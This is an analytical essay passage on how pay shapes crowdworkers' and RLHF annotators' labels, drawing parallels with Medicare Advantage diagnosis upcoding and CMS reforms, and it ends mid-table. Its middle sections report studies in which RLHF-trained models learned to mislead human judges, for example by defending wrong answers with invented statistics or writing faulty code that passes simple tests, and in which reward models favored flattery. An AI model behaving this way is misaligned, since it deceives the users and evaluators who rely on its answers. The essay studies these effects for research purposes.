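Mason and Watts (2009) found that people did more tasks when they were paid more, but were no more accurate. Participants were paid to put shuffled traffic-camera images, taken two seconds apart, back in order. Each was assigned one of three pay levels and one of three difficulty levels without knowing it, according to the Penn Gazette's *The "Dark Matter" of Social Interaction*. With higher pay, those who were already doing badly produced more mediocre work.

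In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found a clearer effect of pay and worked out when to expect one. They paid 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk 50 cents to proofread an article into which they had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. Some workers were offered another dollar if they found at least 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers found. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those offered no bonus. An unconditional extra dollar had the same effect but cost $1.50 per worker instead of 97 cents.

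Ho and colleagues compared two groups of workers who were offered no bonus. They told one group that finding a single mistake would guarantee their basic pay of 50 cents, and told the other nothing about what would count as acceptable work. The first group found 1.5 fewer mistakes. Fear of rejection apparently increased effort about as much as a bonus of twice the basic pay.

Ho and colleagues explain this with a simple model, in which a worker chooses the quality of work, q, that maximizes

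(base pay × chance of acceptance) + (bonus × chance of earning it) − cost of effort

The chances and the cost all depend on q, and the chances are the worker's own estimates. If the base pay is guaranteed, the first term is the same for any q and no longer gives the worker a reason to do better. If acceptance is uncertain, higher base pay gives the worker more to lose, so it can improve quality. This could explain why higher pay didn't help in the traffic experiment. Ho and colleagues suggest that its extra instructions may have settled workers' ideas about what was acceptable.

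Uncertainty itself seemed to make people work harder. There were only 20 mistakes, so a target of 25 percent of the mistakes others found could not exceed five. Yet workers with this target found 1.9 more mistakes than workers whose target was five. The extra effort is good for proofreading because it goes into finding real mistakes, but an annotator who compares two essays without knowing the standard may put it into working out what the reviewer likes.

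Bonuses also have to be large enough to notice. An extra 5 cents made little difference to the proofreaders. Yin, Chen and Sun found in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that experiment was four times the base pay, so all the bonuses may have been large enough to get people's full effort.

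Ho and colleagues then tried bonuses on other tasks:

| Task | Did more time go with better work? | Did a bonus improve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per extra minute | Yes |
| Spotting differences between two images | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute | Yes |
| Copying out handwriting | No | Barely, and only on the harder image |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No | No |

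The handwriting was so easy that workers got 95.2 percent of the words right without a bonus. They got only 75.4 percent right for the speech, but a bonus still didn't help, presumably because people can't hear better by trying harder. Annotation for AI systems includes some work that depends on effort and some that depends on ability. Checking a legal citation takes time, and a bonus might well persuade annotators to spend more of it. An extra dollar won't help an annotator who can't follow a proof, so there is a good argument for hiring mathematicians to do that work.

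In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen asked 307 people to label 100 photographs of building entrances according to whether a wheelchair user could get in. Everyone received £4.50. People in half of the experimental groups could earn another £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct. The bonus raised accuracy only from 78.2 to 80.1 percent, while time per image rose from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds.

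The small effect isn't very surprising given how the bonus worked. Going from 78 to 80 percent accuracy raised a labeler's chance of winning it from about 62 to about 68 percent, so two more correct labels in every hundred were worth about 18 pence.

Instructions mattered more than the bonus. People given precise rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail, reached 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 74.9 percent among people told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. The bonus made a significant difference only among people with the precise rules. However, a researcher had used those same rules to set the correct answers, so someone with the vaguer instruction who reasonably accepted a gentle ramp without a handrail would have been marked wrong. Some of the gain from precise rules is therefore closer agreement with the researcher, and the experiment can't show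 how much is better judgment about wheelchair access.

Paying workers to agree with each other has also worked well in an experiment. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters*, compared social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk. Workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating other workers' answers. Workers without a special incentive got 2.08 answers right on average, and penalizing disagreement with other workers added almost half a correct answer, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Another successful scheme asked people to think about how others would respond. The questions had correct answers, so an attentive worker could expect other attentive workers to agree. On a matter of taste, the same penalty would reward guessing the majority answer, as in the earlier table.

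The form of payment can affect how people work even when the total doesn't change. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues found that payment schemes that cost about the same led to significant differences in work quality and time spent.

All of these experiments used short tasks and small payments, mostly on marketplaces for casual work. An attorney earning $400 an hour may take more professional pride in the result but has much more to lose by annoying a reviewer. The experiments provide little evidence about which matters more.

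### How many annotators let an AI model do the work?

Workers who are paid the same for any acceptable answer can save effort by asking a chatbot for one. In the best-known early study, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarize a text.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) paid 250 people about $15 an hour to answer a survey on drones and privacy, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who admitted using a language model, who copied a question and pasted in outside text, or who pasted something into every open-ended answer. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 83.7 percent of 49 people on Mechanical Turk and 8 percent of 50 people on Prolific, a rival platform popular with academics.

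Both groups had approval rates above 98 percent. On Mechanical Turk, a near-perfect record evidently meant only that previous customers had accepted a worker's answers, perhaps without being able to tell whether the worker had written them.

Attempts to stop workers from using AI had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use it, they flagged nobody, only four fewer people than without the request. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. Their lower-bound estimate of AI use fell to 27.5 percent, but 29.4 percent of the responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Many of these workers had apparently never intended to put effort into the survey, so they gave useless answers when they couldn't paste.

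The people whom Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else, though the difference could be chance. Many researchers look for suspiciously fast work, but that check may miss people like these. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and 28 of the 44 mentioned unusual speed as a clue, making it one of the two most common.

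Of the same 44 researchers, 17 rejected the submissions, 17 blocked the workers, and seven withheld pay. Thirteen took no action against anyone, and six kept the AI-written answers in their data without special treatment. A worker who uses a chatbot therefore faces a modest risk of losing pay, and an honest worker with a polished style faces some risk of being falsely accused.

Low-effort work also raises the cost of usable labels. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid 41 crowdworkers to interpret the word "they" in sentences and had to discard the work of 23 of them, mainly because of inattention. This raised the price from $40.98 per 100 examples to $93.33 per 100 usable ones, compared with $68.75 for local students.

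Survey respondents are not alignment annotators, so these figures don't measure the share of preference labels that come from a chatbot. Vendors screen their workers more thoroughly, and some, like Mercor, install monitoring software. But a preference label is much easier to fake than a written answer. Xu and Malkin's method depends on text that people paste into a form, so it would not detect an annotator who photographs two answers with a phone, asks a chatbot which is better and clicks on the chatbot's choice.

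Paying annotators for agreement could encourage them to use chatbots. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers resembled one another more than human ones did. If several annotators consult the same chatbot, they will tend to agree with one another and, if its answers are conventional, with the reviewer. The vendor would see high agreement, but the labels would not be independent, as they need to be for researchers to estimate error rates from several labels per case.

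### How do annotators' incentives compare with insurers'?

In the earlier example of Mr. Smith, adding one diagnosis was worth an extra $1,968 a year to his insurer. A GlobalLogic rater who spent ten minutes comparing two answers earned roughly $2.70 to $3.50 whichever one they chose.

| | Insurer reporting a diagnosis | Annotator comparing two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Label that pays more | A diagnosis in a payment category | Usually neither |
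| Main way to gain | Report more such diagnoses | Finish sooner, win approval, stay on the project |
| Who checks | Auditors, who read few charts, often years later | Reviewers and hidden test items |
| Likely errors | Too many of the diagnoses that pay | Shortcuts, and answers that a reviewer is expected to like |

We can predict the direction of an insurer's errors from Medicare's price list, but nothing similar exists for annotators. A vendor's guidelines and its reviewers' habits offer some clues, though the bias will differ between projects and may change when a new reviewer arrives. It can also be more widespread than upcoding. A few insurers account for much of the extra coding in Medicare, whereas thousands of annotators on a project could all adopt the same guess about what the client wants.

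Annotators do sometimes gain from giving a particular answer, because hidden test items tie their pay to the expected one. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer cautious replies and the test items match, a rater who finds a cautious reply useless still has a good reason to mark it as better. The developer may want this, since guidelines exist to make labels consistent. But the label then records the developer's policy and shouldn't be read as evidence of what people prefer.

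Paying annotators for what they find is the scheme most like paying for diagnoses. Ho and colleagues gave one group of proofreaders a bonus for finding at least five mistakes, so each worker had a reason to keep reporting mistakes until they reached five. The published results count only real mistakes, so they don't show whether anyone reported false ones. Paying annotators for each harmful reply they could get from a chatbot would similarly tempt them to call borderline replies harmful.

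If a vendor paid experts only for problems that the current model gets wrong, it could end up paying for many wrong answer keys, because the experts supply the keys and a wrong key makes the model appear to fail. Suppose experts write 100 problems with honest mistakes in ten of the keys, and the model solves 80 percent of the problems. The model would appear to fail on all ten problems with wrong keys and would really fail on 18 of the other 90. The vendor would pay for 28 problems, and more than a third of them would have wrong answers. This could happen without any expert cheating, and an expert who did cheat would be hard to distinguish from the rest.

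Vendors have their own interest in the labels, because they need developers to accept the data and order more. A vendor that employs both the annotators and the reviewers can make its data look better by having reviewers pass doubtful work, so its internal quality figures call for caution.

Annotators might also have a reason to label badly if their work trains a system to replace them, as GlobalLogic's raters feared. But one rater among thousands could do little to delay an automatic rater and would risk immediate dismissal by trying. Liu and colleagues mention a theoretical study by Hao and Duan (2024) of annotators who misreport their preferences to pull a model toward their own interests. This would be worthwhile only for someone whose labels carried unusual weight, such as one of a few experts writing the rubrics for an entire field.

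## Do preference labels carry such distortions into models, and how could one tell?

When hurried annotators click at random, a reward model mostly just learns people's preferences less precisely. But a shortcut that many annotators share, such as picking the longer answer, can change which answers the model scores highest.

The standard formula shows why. If a share p of annotators choose answer A over answer B, a well-fitted reward model gives A a lead of ln(p / (1 − p)) points, so a share of 70 percent gives a lead of 0.85. The table shows what happens when annotators judge only half of the comparisons carefully and click at random on the rest:

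| Careful annotators who prefer A | A's lead if all labels are careful | Share choosing A with random clicks | A's lead with random clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 |

A stays ahead in every row, but its lead shrinks, and large leads shrink most. An almost unanimous preference counts for more than five times as much as a mild one with careful labels, but less than three times as much with random clicks.

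A developer could easily correct for uniform shrinkage. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect on training as changing the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to the original model. But no single constant restores the leads in the table.

The uneven shrinkage could even make a model more sycophantic, meaning readier to endorse what the user believes. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can reply with one answer that agrees or with any of ten equally likely corrections. Annotators choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time against each of nine clumsy corrections, but only 1 percent of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The tenth scores so highly that the corrections average about 0.09 points more than the agreeing answer. If annotators click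 at random on half of the comparisons, the excellent correction's advantage shrinks, and the agreeing answer scores about 0.07 points above the corrections' average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when training changes a model only slightly, this average difference determines whether agreement becomes more or less common. Random clicks could therefore make agreement more common, even though they don't change which answer annotators choose more often in any of the comparisons.

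The table follows Liu and colleagues' model of random clicking. They cite studies that found noise rates above 20 percent in many preference datasets. Half of random clicks would be right by luck, so if random clicks alone made 20 percent of labels wrong, annotators would be clicking at random on at least 40 percent of items.

### What does a shared shortcut do?

Now suppose that annotators judge half of the comparisons carefully and pick the longer answer in the rest.

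| Careful annotators' view | Longer answer's lead if all labels are careful | Share choosing it with the shortcut | Its lead with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer the longer answer | 0.85 | 85% | 1.73 |
| Evenly split | 0 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 70% prefer the shorter answer | −0.85 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% prefer the shorter answer | −2.20 | 55% | 0.20 |

The longer answer now wins in every row, including the one where nine in ten careful annotators think it is worse. Even when annotators use the shortcut less often, it can reverse a mild preference. If 70 percent of careful annotators prefer the shorter answer, the longer one wins once the shortcut decides more than about 29 percent of comparisons.

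Training can also enlarge a small bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under strain, for example after reading distressing material, may prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. In their hypothetical example, a fifth of labels come from strained annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If annotators would otherwise be evenly split, 53 percent choose it, which gives it a reward lead of 0.12. Fully effective training then multiplies the answer's odds by e^(0.12/k), where k is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. If k is 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, an assistant that used to give the two answers equally often would give the comforting one 77 percent of the time.

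Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and haven't measured the effect. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from people who screen harmful content, and far less is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

### Do reward models favor length, lists and flattery?

Real reward models pick up shortcuts of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest much the same. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Four reward models scored both versions of every answer, and three people judged each pair.

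The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent of the time. They disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4 percent of pairs, averaged over the five features. The disagreement rate was more than half for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15 percent for lists. People evidently like lists too, so some of the models' preference for them may be correct.

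The same leanings appeared, more weakly, in the data used to train the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained a list, labelers chose it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 percent. These leanings matter even if a reward model learns them accurately. A 65.5 percent share corresponds to a lead of 0.64 points, so if two answers differ only in that one has a list, the model will score that answer higher every time.

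That can't be the whole explanation, though. On average across the five features, a reward model tended to choose the response with more of the feature (a correlation of +0.36), while the human judges slightly tended to choose the one with less (−0.12).

To check whether pay caused the leanings in the training data, one can compare the original labelers with this study's human judges, who were also paid but under conditions that encouraged care. For four of the five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues hired judges on Prolific at about $15 an hour, asked them to explain each choice in writing and warned them that careless work would not be accepted. Each person could judge at most three pairs per study. If haste had produced the original leanings, these judges should have shown weaker ones. They did for jargon, but they liked lists more than the original labelers had, and their views of length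 and flattery were about the same. The comparison is rough because rewriting an answer makes the feature more conspicuous. The training collection also pools several datasets, so it can't show how any particular labeler's pay affected the choices.

### Is low effort to blame?

Another clue is how consistently annotators rate the same material. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of ratings that one person gave to the same or very similar material. In the PRISM dataset, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20 percent of 683 such pairs. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

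Some of these annotators were surely careless, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among those who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. They argue that people often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. Working more slowly or earning more wouldn't give such a person an opinion about a greeting.

They also argue that the inconsistency is biased toward leniency. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. This matters to anyone who uses the ratings, but it is weaker evidence of that bias than it appears. If most of the prompts deserve ratings above 50, people who answer at random will lower the average even if they aren't lenient. And someone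 who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent, so the consistent group may also include some people who weren't reading the prompts.

Neither dataset was designed to test the effect of pay, but the results suggest that better-paid annotators would still contradict themselves on many of the value-laden questions that developers most want to settle.

### Does training raise approval more than correctness?

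Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People judged the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, so they could check whether people's judgments were right.

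| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; evaluators with no time limit | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; votes by Chatbot Arena users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, but the judges' false-report rate, α (last two columns), rose by 18 to 24 points. After training, the models defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all the simple tests the judges wrote.

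The hurried judges only tested the models, and none of their verdicts went into the training rewards, although the result is often taken as a lesson about hurried annotators. The programming reward came closest to using hurried judgments, because it imitated the habits of such judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. For the reading questions, evaluators with no time limit produced a reward that the model learned to exploit just as badly. The effect therefore doesn't require hurried training labels, though haste may well make it worse.

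Poor incentives for the judges don't explain it either. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem seems to come from training hard against a reward shaped by people's mistakes, whatever caused those mistakes.

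More recent work by Shapira and colleagues supports parts of this account. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each one, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. The researchers also generated several replies to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score, and less common on the rest.

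The 30 to 40 percent figure doesn't by itself show that the reward model is biased toward flattery. A reward model that couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones would favor agreement on about half of the questions. One that could identify the correct answer to only 20 to 40 percent of the questions, and chose at random on the rest, would favor agreement on 30 to 40 percent. The reward model favored agreement on somewhat more questions when the user challenged the assistant's first answer with "Are you sure?", which suggests that pressure from the user matters too.

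Lamparth and colleagues got a different result when they trained a small open model against a public reward model. Ordinary training barely changed the model's factual accuracy or stated confidence. When they subtracted points for long answers, the answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the model got fewer trivia questions right. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. The harm came entirely from how the training used the reward, since nobody had changed the labels or anyone's pay.

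### Would unpaid judges make the same mistakes?

The Chatbot Arena votes in Wen and colleagues' experiment allow a partial comparison. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website type a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. They earn nothing for choosing a particular answer or voting quickly. Yet training on their votes raised the approval of wrong answers by 23.5 points, close to the 24.1 points for the evaluators with no time limit, so the weakness evidently persists without pay.

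However, Arena visitors differ from paid annotators in more than pay. They are anonymous and untrained, and Wen and colleagues note that such users may spend only about a minute on a judgment. They also judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because people who believe something false tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If Arena labels favored sycophantic answers more than a vendor's labels did, the cause could be the lack of pay or the visitors' attachment to their own opinions.

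AI judges don't earn wages, but they can favor flattery too. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, three commercial language models chose the flattering version of an answer roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for people. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to choices that Gemma, an open model from Google, made while following the written principles Anthropic uses for its Claude models. The reward model gave extra points for sycophancy, even though those principles discourage it.

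A reward model can therefore come to favor flattery without paid annotators. But AI judges learned from human writing and probably from human ratings, so they may repeat habits that paid annotators helped to create, and they can't serve as the missing unpaid comparison group.

### What comparison is missing?

Researchers who study diagnosis codes can compare private plans with traditional Medicare. None of the studies of preference labels has an equivalent comparison group, which would judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions but without the incentive in question.

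Which annotators count as working "without the incentive" depends on the suspected distortion. To study haste, researchers would need annotators who lose nothing by taking longer. To study guessing what a reviewer wants, they would need annotators whose work no reviewer will reject. Neither group would be a perfect standard, since people with unlimited time still get bored. Traditional Medicare is also an imperfect benchmark, but it has been very useful.

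Public data can't currently fill the gap. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that a typical preference dataset contains the request, the two answers, the choice and often the time. It may not identify the annotator, and it usually omits workload, breaks and what the person had labeled earlier. Without these records and the pay rule, a researcher can see that longer answers win but not whether they win more often at the end of a shift or when annotators are paid per task. Vendors probably hold much of this information.

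### Which tests could show whether pay is responsible?

The tests proposed below adapt the Medicare methods to preference labels. None of the studies above has run them in this form.

**A vendor can make its annotators' work comparable by assigning pairs at random.** Chang and colleagues, by contrast, have to assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics are comparable, whichever insurer they have, in order to rank insurers. Suppose two annotators each judge 400 randomly assigned pairs in which one answer is clearly longer. If one picks the longer answer 62 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials. The vendor would also have to record skipped items, or annotators could undo the random assignment by avoiding hard ones.

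Like a difference in coding intensity, this gap wouldn't show which annotator was right. It would also miss a shortcut that everyone used equally.

**Varying the pay at random** addresses both problems, at least for distortions that pay causes. A vendor could pay some annotators by the task and others by the hour with no time limit, and see whether the first group chooses longer or more confident answers more often. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 53 percent, the vendor would need about 4,400 independent comparisons under each scheme. One person's choices tend to be correlated, so the real number would be larger. It would be about 26,000 under each scheme if each annotator judged 100 pairs and the correlation were 0.05. Having every annotator work under both schemes, in random order, would reduce the number considerably.

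The comparison should be run within each vendor rather than between two vendors. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, annotators work in groups of 200 who share conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Such a group provides only about as much information as ten independent people, so two vendors could easily differ for reasons unrelated to pay.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) show in *Bias in the Loop* that experiments of this kind are practical. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. A randomly chosen half could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10 percent, but the bonus had no consistent effect. In a separate random split, some people had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong and missed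 more errors.

That second result comes closest here to showing what happens when one label pays better than another. Everyone earned the same £1.95, but for some people "incorrect" took more work than "correct", so "correct" paid better for the time it took. The harm doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which was slightly higher in the group with the extra work, 68 percent compared with 66, because these people also rejected fewer correct figures. A test of pay should therefore count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

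The researchers should then train a reward model on the labels from each pay scheme and an assistant on each reward model, because checking the labels and scores alone isn't enough. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that removes a bias and one that merely moves it to another feature can produce exactly the same results on a fixed set of answers, even if the checker knows the true quality of every answer. The difference may appear only in what the trained assistant writes. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that came with the evidence needed to tell the two apart.

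**A test should include features that the incentive shouldn't affect.** Zapzalka and colleagues checked their method on diagnoses that earn insurers nothing. For preference labels, the right control depends on the incentive. Suppose reviewers look for sources but ignore spelling conventions. Telling a random half of annotators that a reviewer will check their work might strengthen their preference for answers with sources, but it shouldn't affect their choice between British and American spelling. If both preferences changed, something other than the reviewers' rule would probably be responsible. Haste needs a different control, because hurried annotators neglect whatever nobody checks. One possible control is whether an answer is in the language the user requested, since even a hurried annotator would notice that.

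Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some comparisons twice. An annotator who always clicks at random will repeat the same choice half the time, and one who is careful on half the items and clicks at random on the rest will repeat it 75 percent of the time, if they always remember their careful choices. Liu and colleagues estimate that checking against an expert's labels would take 100 to 500 items per annotator for three of four public datasets, even under favorable assumptions, and that repetition can do better. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice and pass this check. The second showing should therefore swap the order of the answers or cut the padding from the longer one. If an annotator's choice changes when only the padding is removed, the choice depended on length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models in a similar way,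 using school mathematics because a solution can become longer or shorter and still be correct.

**Follow the answers after labeling.** Some labels concern facts that later events can test, such as whether a program keeps working after a company adopts it. Zapzalka and colleagues' formula for false diagnoses then carries over. Suppose correct programs pass the later test 80 percent of the time and wrong ones 20 percent, a difference of 60 points. Programs that annotators marked correct pass 65 percent of the time, and those they marked wrong pass 20 percent, a difference of 45 points. The shortfall is 15 of 60 points, so a quarter of the "correct" marks are false. This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

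- The 60-point difference comes from programs labeled without the incentive, and it would be the same for the annotators' programs.
- Annotators never mark a correct program as wrong. If a tenth of the programs marked wrong were actually correct, the estimate would rise from 25 to 35 percent.
- The falsely approved programs are typical of wrong programs. If they were unusually convincing and passed 40 percent of the time, the estimate would fall to about 17 percent.
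- The mark itself doesn't affect the later test, for example by leading engineers to look after approved programs more carefully.

The second and third assumptions are doubtful for annotators. Unlike an insurer looking for extra diagnoses, annotators make mistakes in both directions. Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that training produces incorrect programs that people mistake for correct ones.

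Preference labels need a slightly different calculation, because a wrong label both promotes the worse answer and demotes the better one. If each pair contains one correct and one wrong program, and a share e of the labels are reversed, chosen programs will pass the later test 60 × (1 − 2e) percentage points more often than rejected ones. A difference of 45 points would then mean that one label in eight is reversed, not one in four. Comparing this share between randomly assigned pay schemes would show how much of the error is due to pay, provided the later test works equally well for both groups. For a choice between two pieces of personal advice, a fair later test may take years or may not exist.

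## Which changes to pay, data or training reduce the distortion?

The most direct remedy is to stop paying for the labels that are easiest to add or exaggerate. CMS has revised Medicare's payment formula this way twice since 2014, so there is some evidence on how long the benefit lasts.

### Taking the money off the easiest diagnoses

The formula that CMS phased in from 2024 to 2026 drops angina and some other heavily coded diagnoses, and it stops paying more for the severe form of some illnesses. All three diabetes categories now carry the same weight, so an insurer gains nothing by recording plain diabetes as diabetes with complications.

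MedPAC credits the revision with cutting coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three phase-in years. Each cut is a third of the 8.8-point gap between the old and new formulas in 2024, because CMS applied another third of the new formula each year. Only the first cut is based on actual risk scores, while the other two are projections that don't account for changes in insurers' coding.

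The cut was generally largest for the insurers that coded most heavily:

| Insurer's coding intensity under the old formula | Share of members | Average change under the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to 0% | 4.8% | −1.6 points |
| 0 to 5% | 9.1% | −7.9 points |
| 5 to 10% | 4.2% | −5.0 points |
| 10 to 15% | 19.3% | −5.5 points |
| 15 to 20% | 30.8% | −8.5 points |
| 20 to 25% | 20.0% | −11.5 points |
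| Over 25% | 1.5% | −23.3 points |

However, the new formula affected insurers with similar coding intensity very differently. Three insurers that had between 14.5 and 14.9 percent under the old formula had 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent under the new one. The third insurer presumably gets more of its extra coding from diagnoses that still raise payments, and the other two could learn to do the same.

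That seems to have happened before. An earlier revision, phased in from 2014 to 2016, also removed heavily coded diagnoses and lowered coding intensity by about 2.5 points. MedPAC saw coding intensity grow faster than usual during the phase-in. Extra payments fell from $7 billion in 2015 to $4 billion in 2016 and 2017, then climbed to $38 billion in 2023, partly because more people joined private plans. *The Game(ing) isn't Over* (Correa and Patil) reports that companies already offer training programs, AI tools and coding manuals for the latest formula.

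On average, members of private plans have not lost benefits. Plans adjusted their bids, and the rebates that pay for extra benefits reached a record $222 per member per month in 2026.

This remedy discards information about real illness. A plan with many angina patients now gets nothing for that diagnosis, so it has a little more reason to prefer members without it. Removing the payment also affects the training data, because insurers lose their reason to look for angina along with their reason to invent angina codes. A model trained on records from before and after the change might learn that angina had become rarer when only the coding had changed.

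### Ignoring diagnoses that no visit supports

For payments in 2027, CMS will stop counting most diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, in which the insurer doesn't say which visit or service a diagnosis came from. Diagnoses from linked chart reviews will still count. CMS found that about 85 percent of the 88.8 million unlinked records insurers submitted in 2023 matched no visit the insurer had reported, even when the dates could differ by up to three days.

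CMS expects the rule to lower payments by 1.53 percent. The cut would have been 1.78 percent without an exception for members who switch from one private insurer to another, since the new insurer may be unable to link a diagnosis to a visit under the old one. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only through chart reviews brought plans about $24 billion in 2023, or 6 percent of payments, so the rule seems to affect about a quarter of that money. It does not cover health risk assessments, which brought in $15 billion, some of which overlaps with the chart review money.

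MedPAC has recommended since 2016 that Medicare ignore diagnoses from health risk assessments and use two years of diagnoses instead of one. A second year would help because a doctor in traditional Medicare who leaves diabetes off every claim one year may well record it the next.

Insurers can probably work around much of the new rule. In a February letter to CMS, published by Brookings (2026), Matthew Fiedler points out that fewer than 0.1 percent of private-plan members had an unlinked record but no reported visit during the year. So insurers nearly always have a visit they could try to link the diagnosis to, and some already link almost all of their diagnoses. Insurers could also encourage doctors to record the diagnosis at a later visit.

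CMS's 85 percent and Fiedler's 0.1 percent are compatible because almost every member with an unlinked record saw some provider that year, but CMS usually couldn't find a visit to the right provider at about the right time. An insurer can fix an unlinked record by reporting the missing visit, as CMS wants, which would improve the records. It might instead attach the diagnosis to a visit at which nobody discussed the condition, which would make a doubtful label look better supported.

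Insurers would pass on some of the cost of this work through higher bids. Fiedler suggests that a larger across-the-board reduction in risk scores could save as much without the paperwork. By his arithmetic, the policies CMS first proposed for 2027 would have lowered private plans' coding advantage by 2.4 points, leaving about 1.6 of MedPAC's 4 points uncorrected. CMS then dropped one of those policies, the refitted formula. Repeating his sum with the final figures (−1.12 percent for the yearly rescaling of scores, −1.53 for chart reviews and +2.50 for a year's expected growth in scores) gives a reduction of only 0.15 points, with the growth more than offsetting the chart-review rule.

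CMS often softens or delays cuts when the industry objects. According to Patil and Schmidt, the final payment rates for 2016 to 2027 averaged 1.26 percentage points more than CMS had first proposed, though part of the difference comes from newer spending data.

MedPAC calculates that CMS would need to cut risk scores by 9.3 percent instead of 5.9 percent to offset average coding intensity in 2026. A uniform cut of that size would take still more from insurers that code lightly, so MedPAC would prefer a policy that cuts the heaviest coders' scores most. Fiedler agrees in principle but considers such a policy difficult in practice, and argues that too small a uniform cut only makes average payments less accurate.

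Without waiting for Medicare, researchers can exclude diagnoses that appear only in a chart review or a health risk assessment from their training data, if the file shows where each diagnosis came from. In 2022, MedPAC counted 9.0 million payment-category diagnoses that appeared only in chart reviews and 5.7 million that appeared only in health risk assessments. Some patients with these diagnoses certainly had the disease, so a model trained on the remaining labels would learn who was treated for a condition and would underestimate how many people have it.

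### Changing who pays the checker

Changing the pay per label does not make a checker independent of the person being checked. The best experiment on this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state regulator. The experiment randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest in the old one.

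| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
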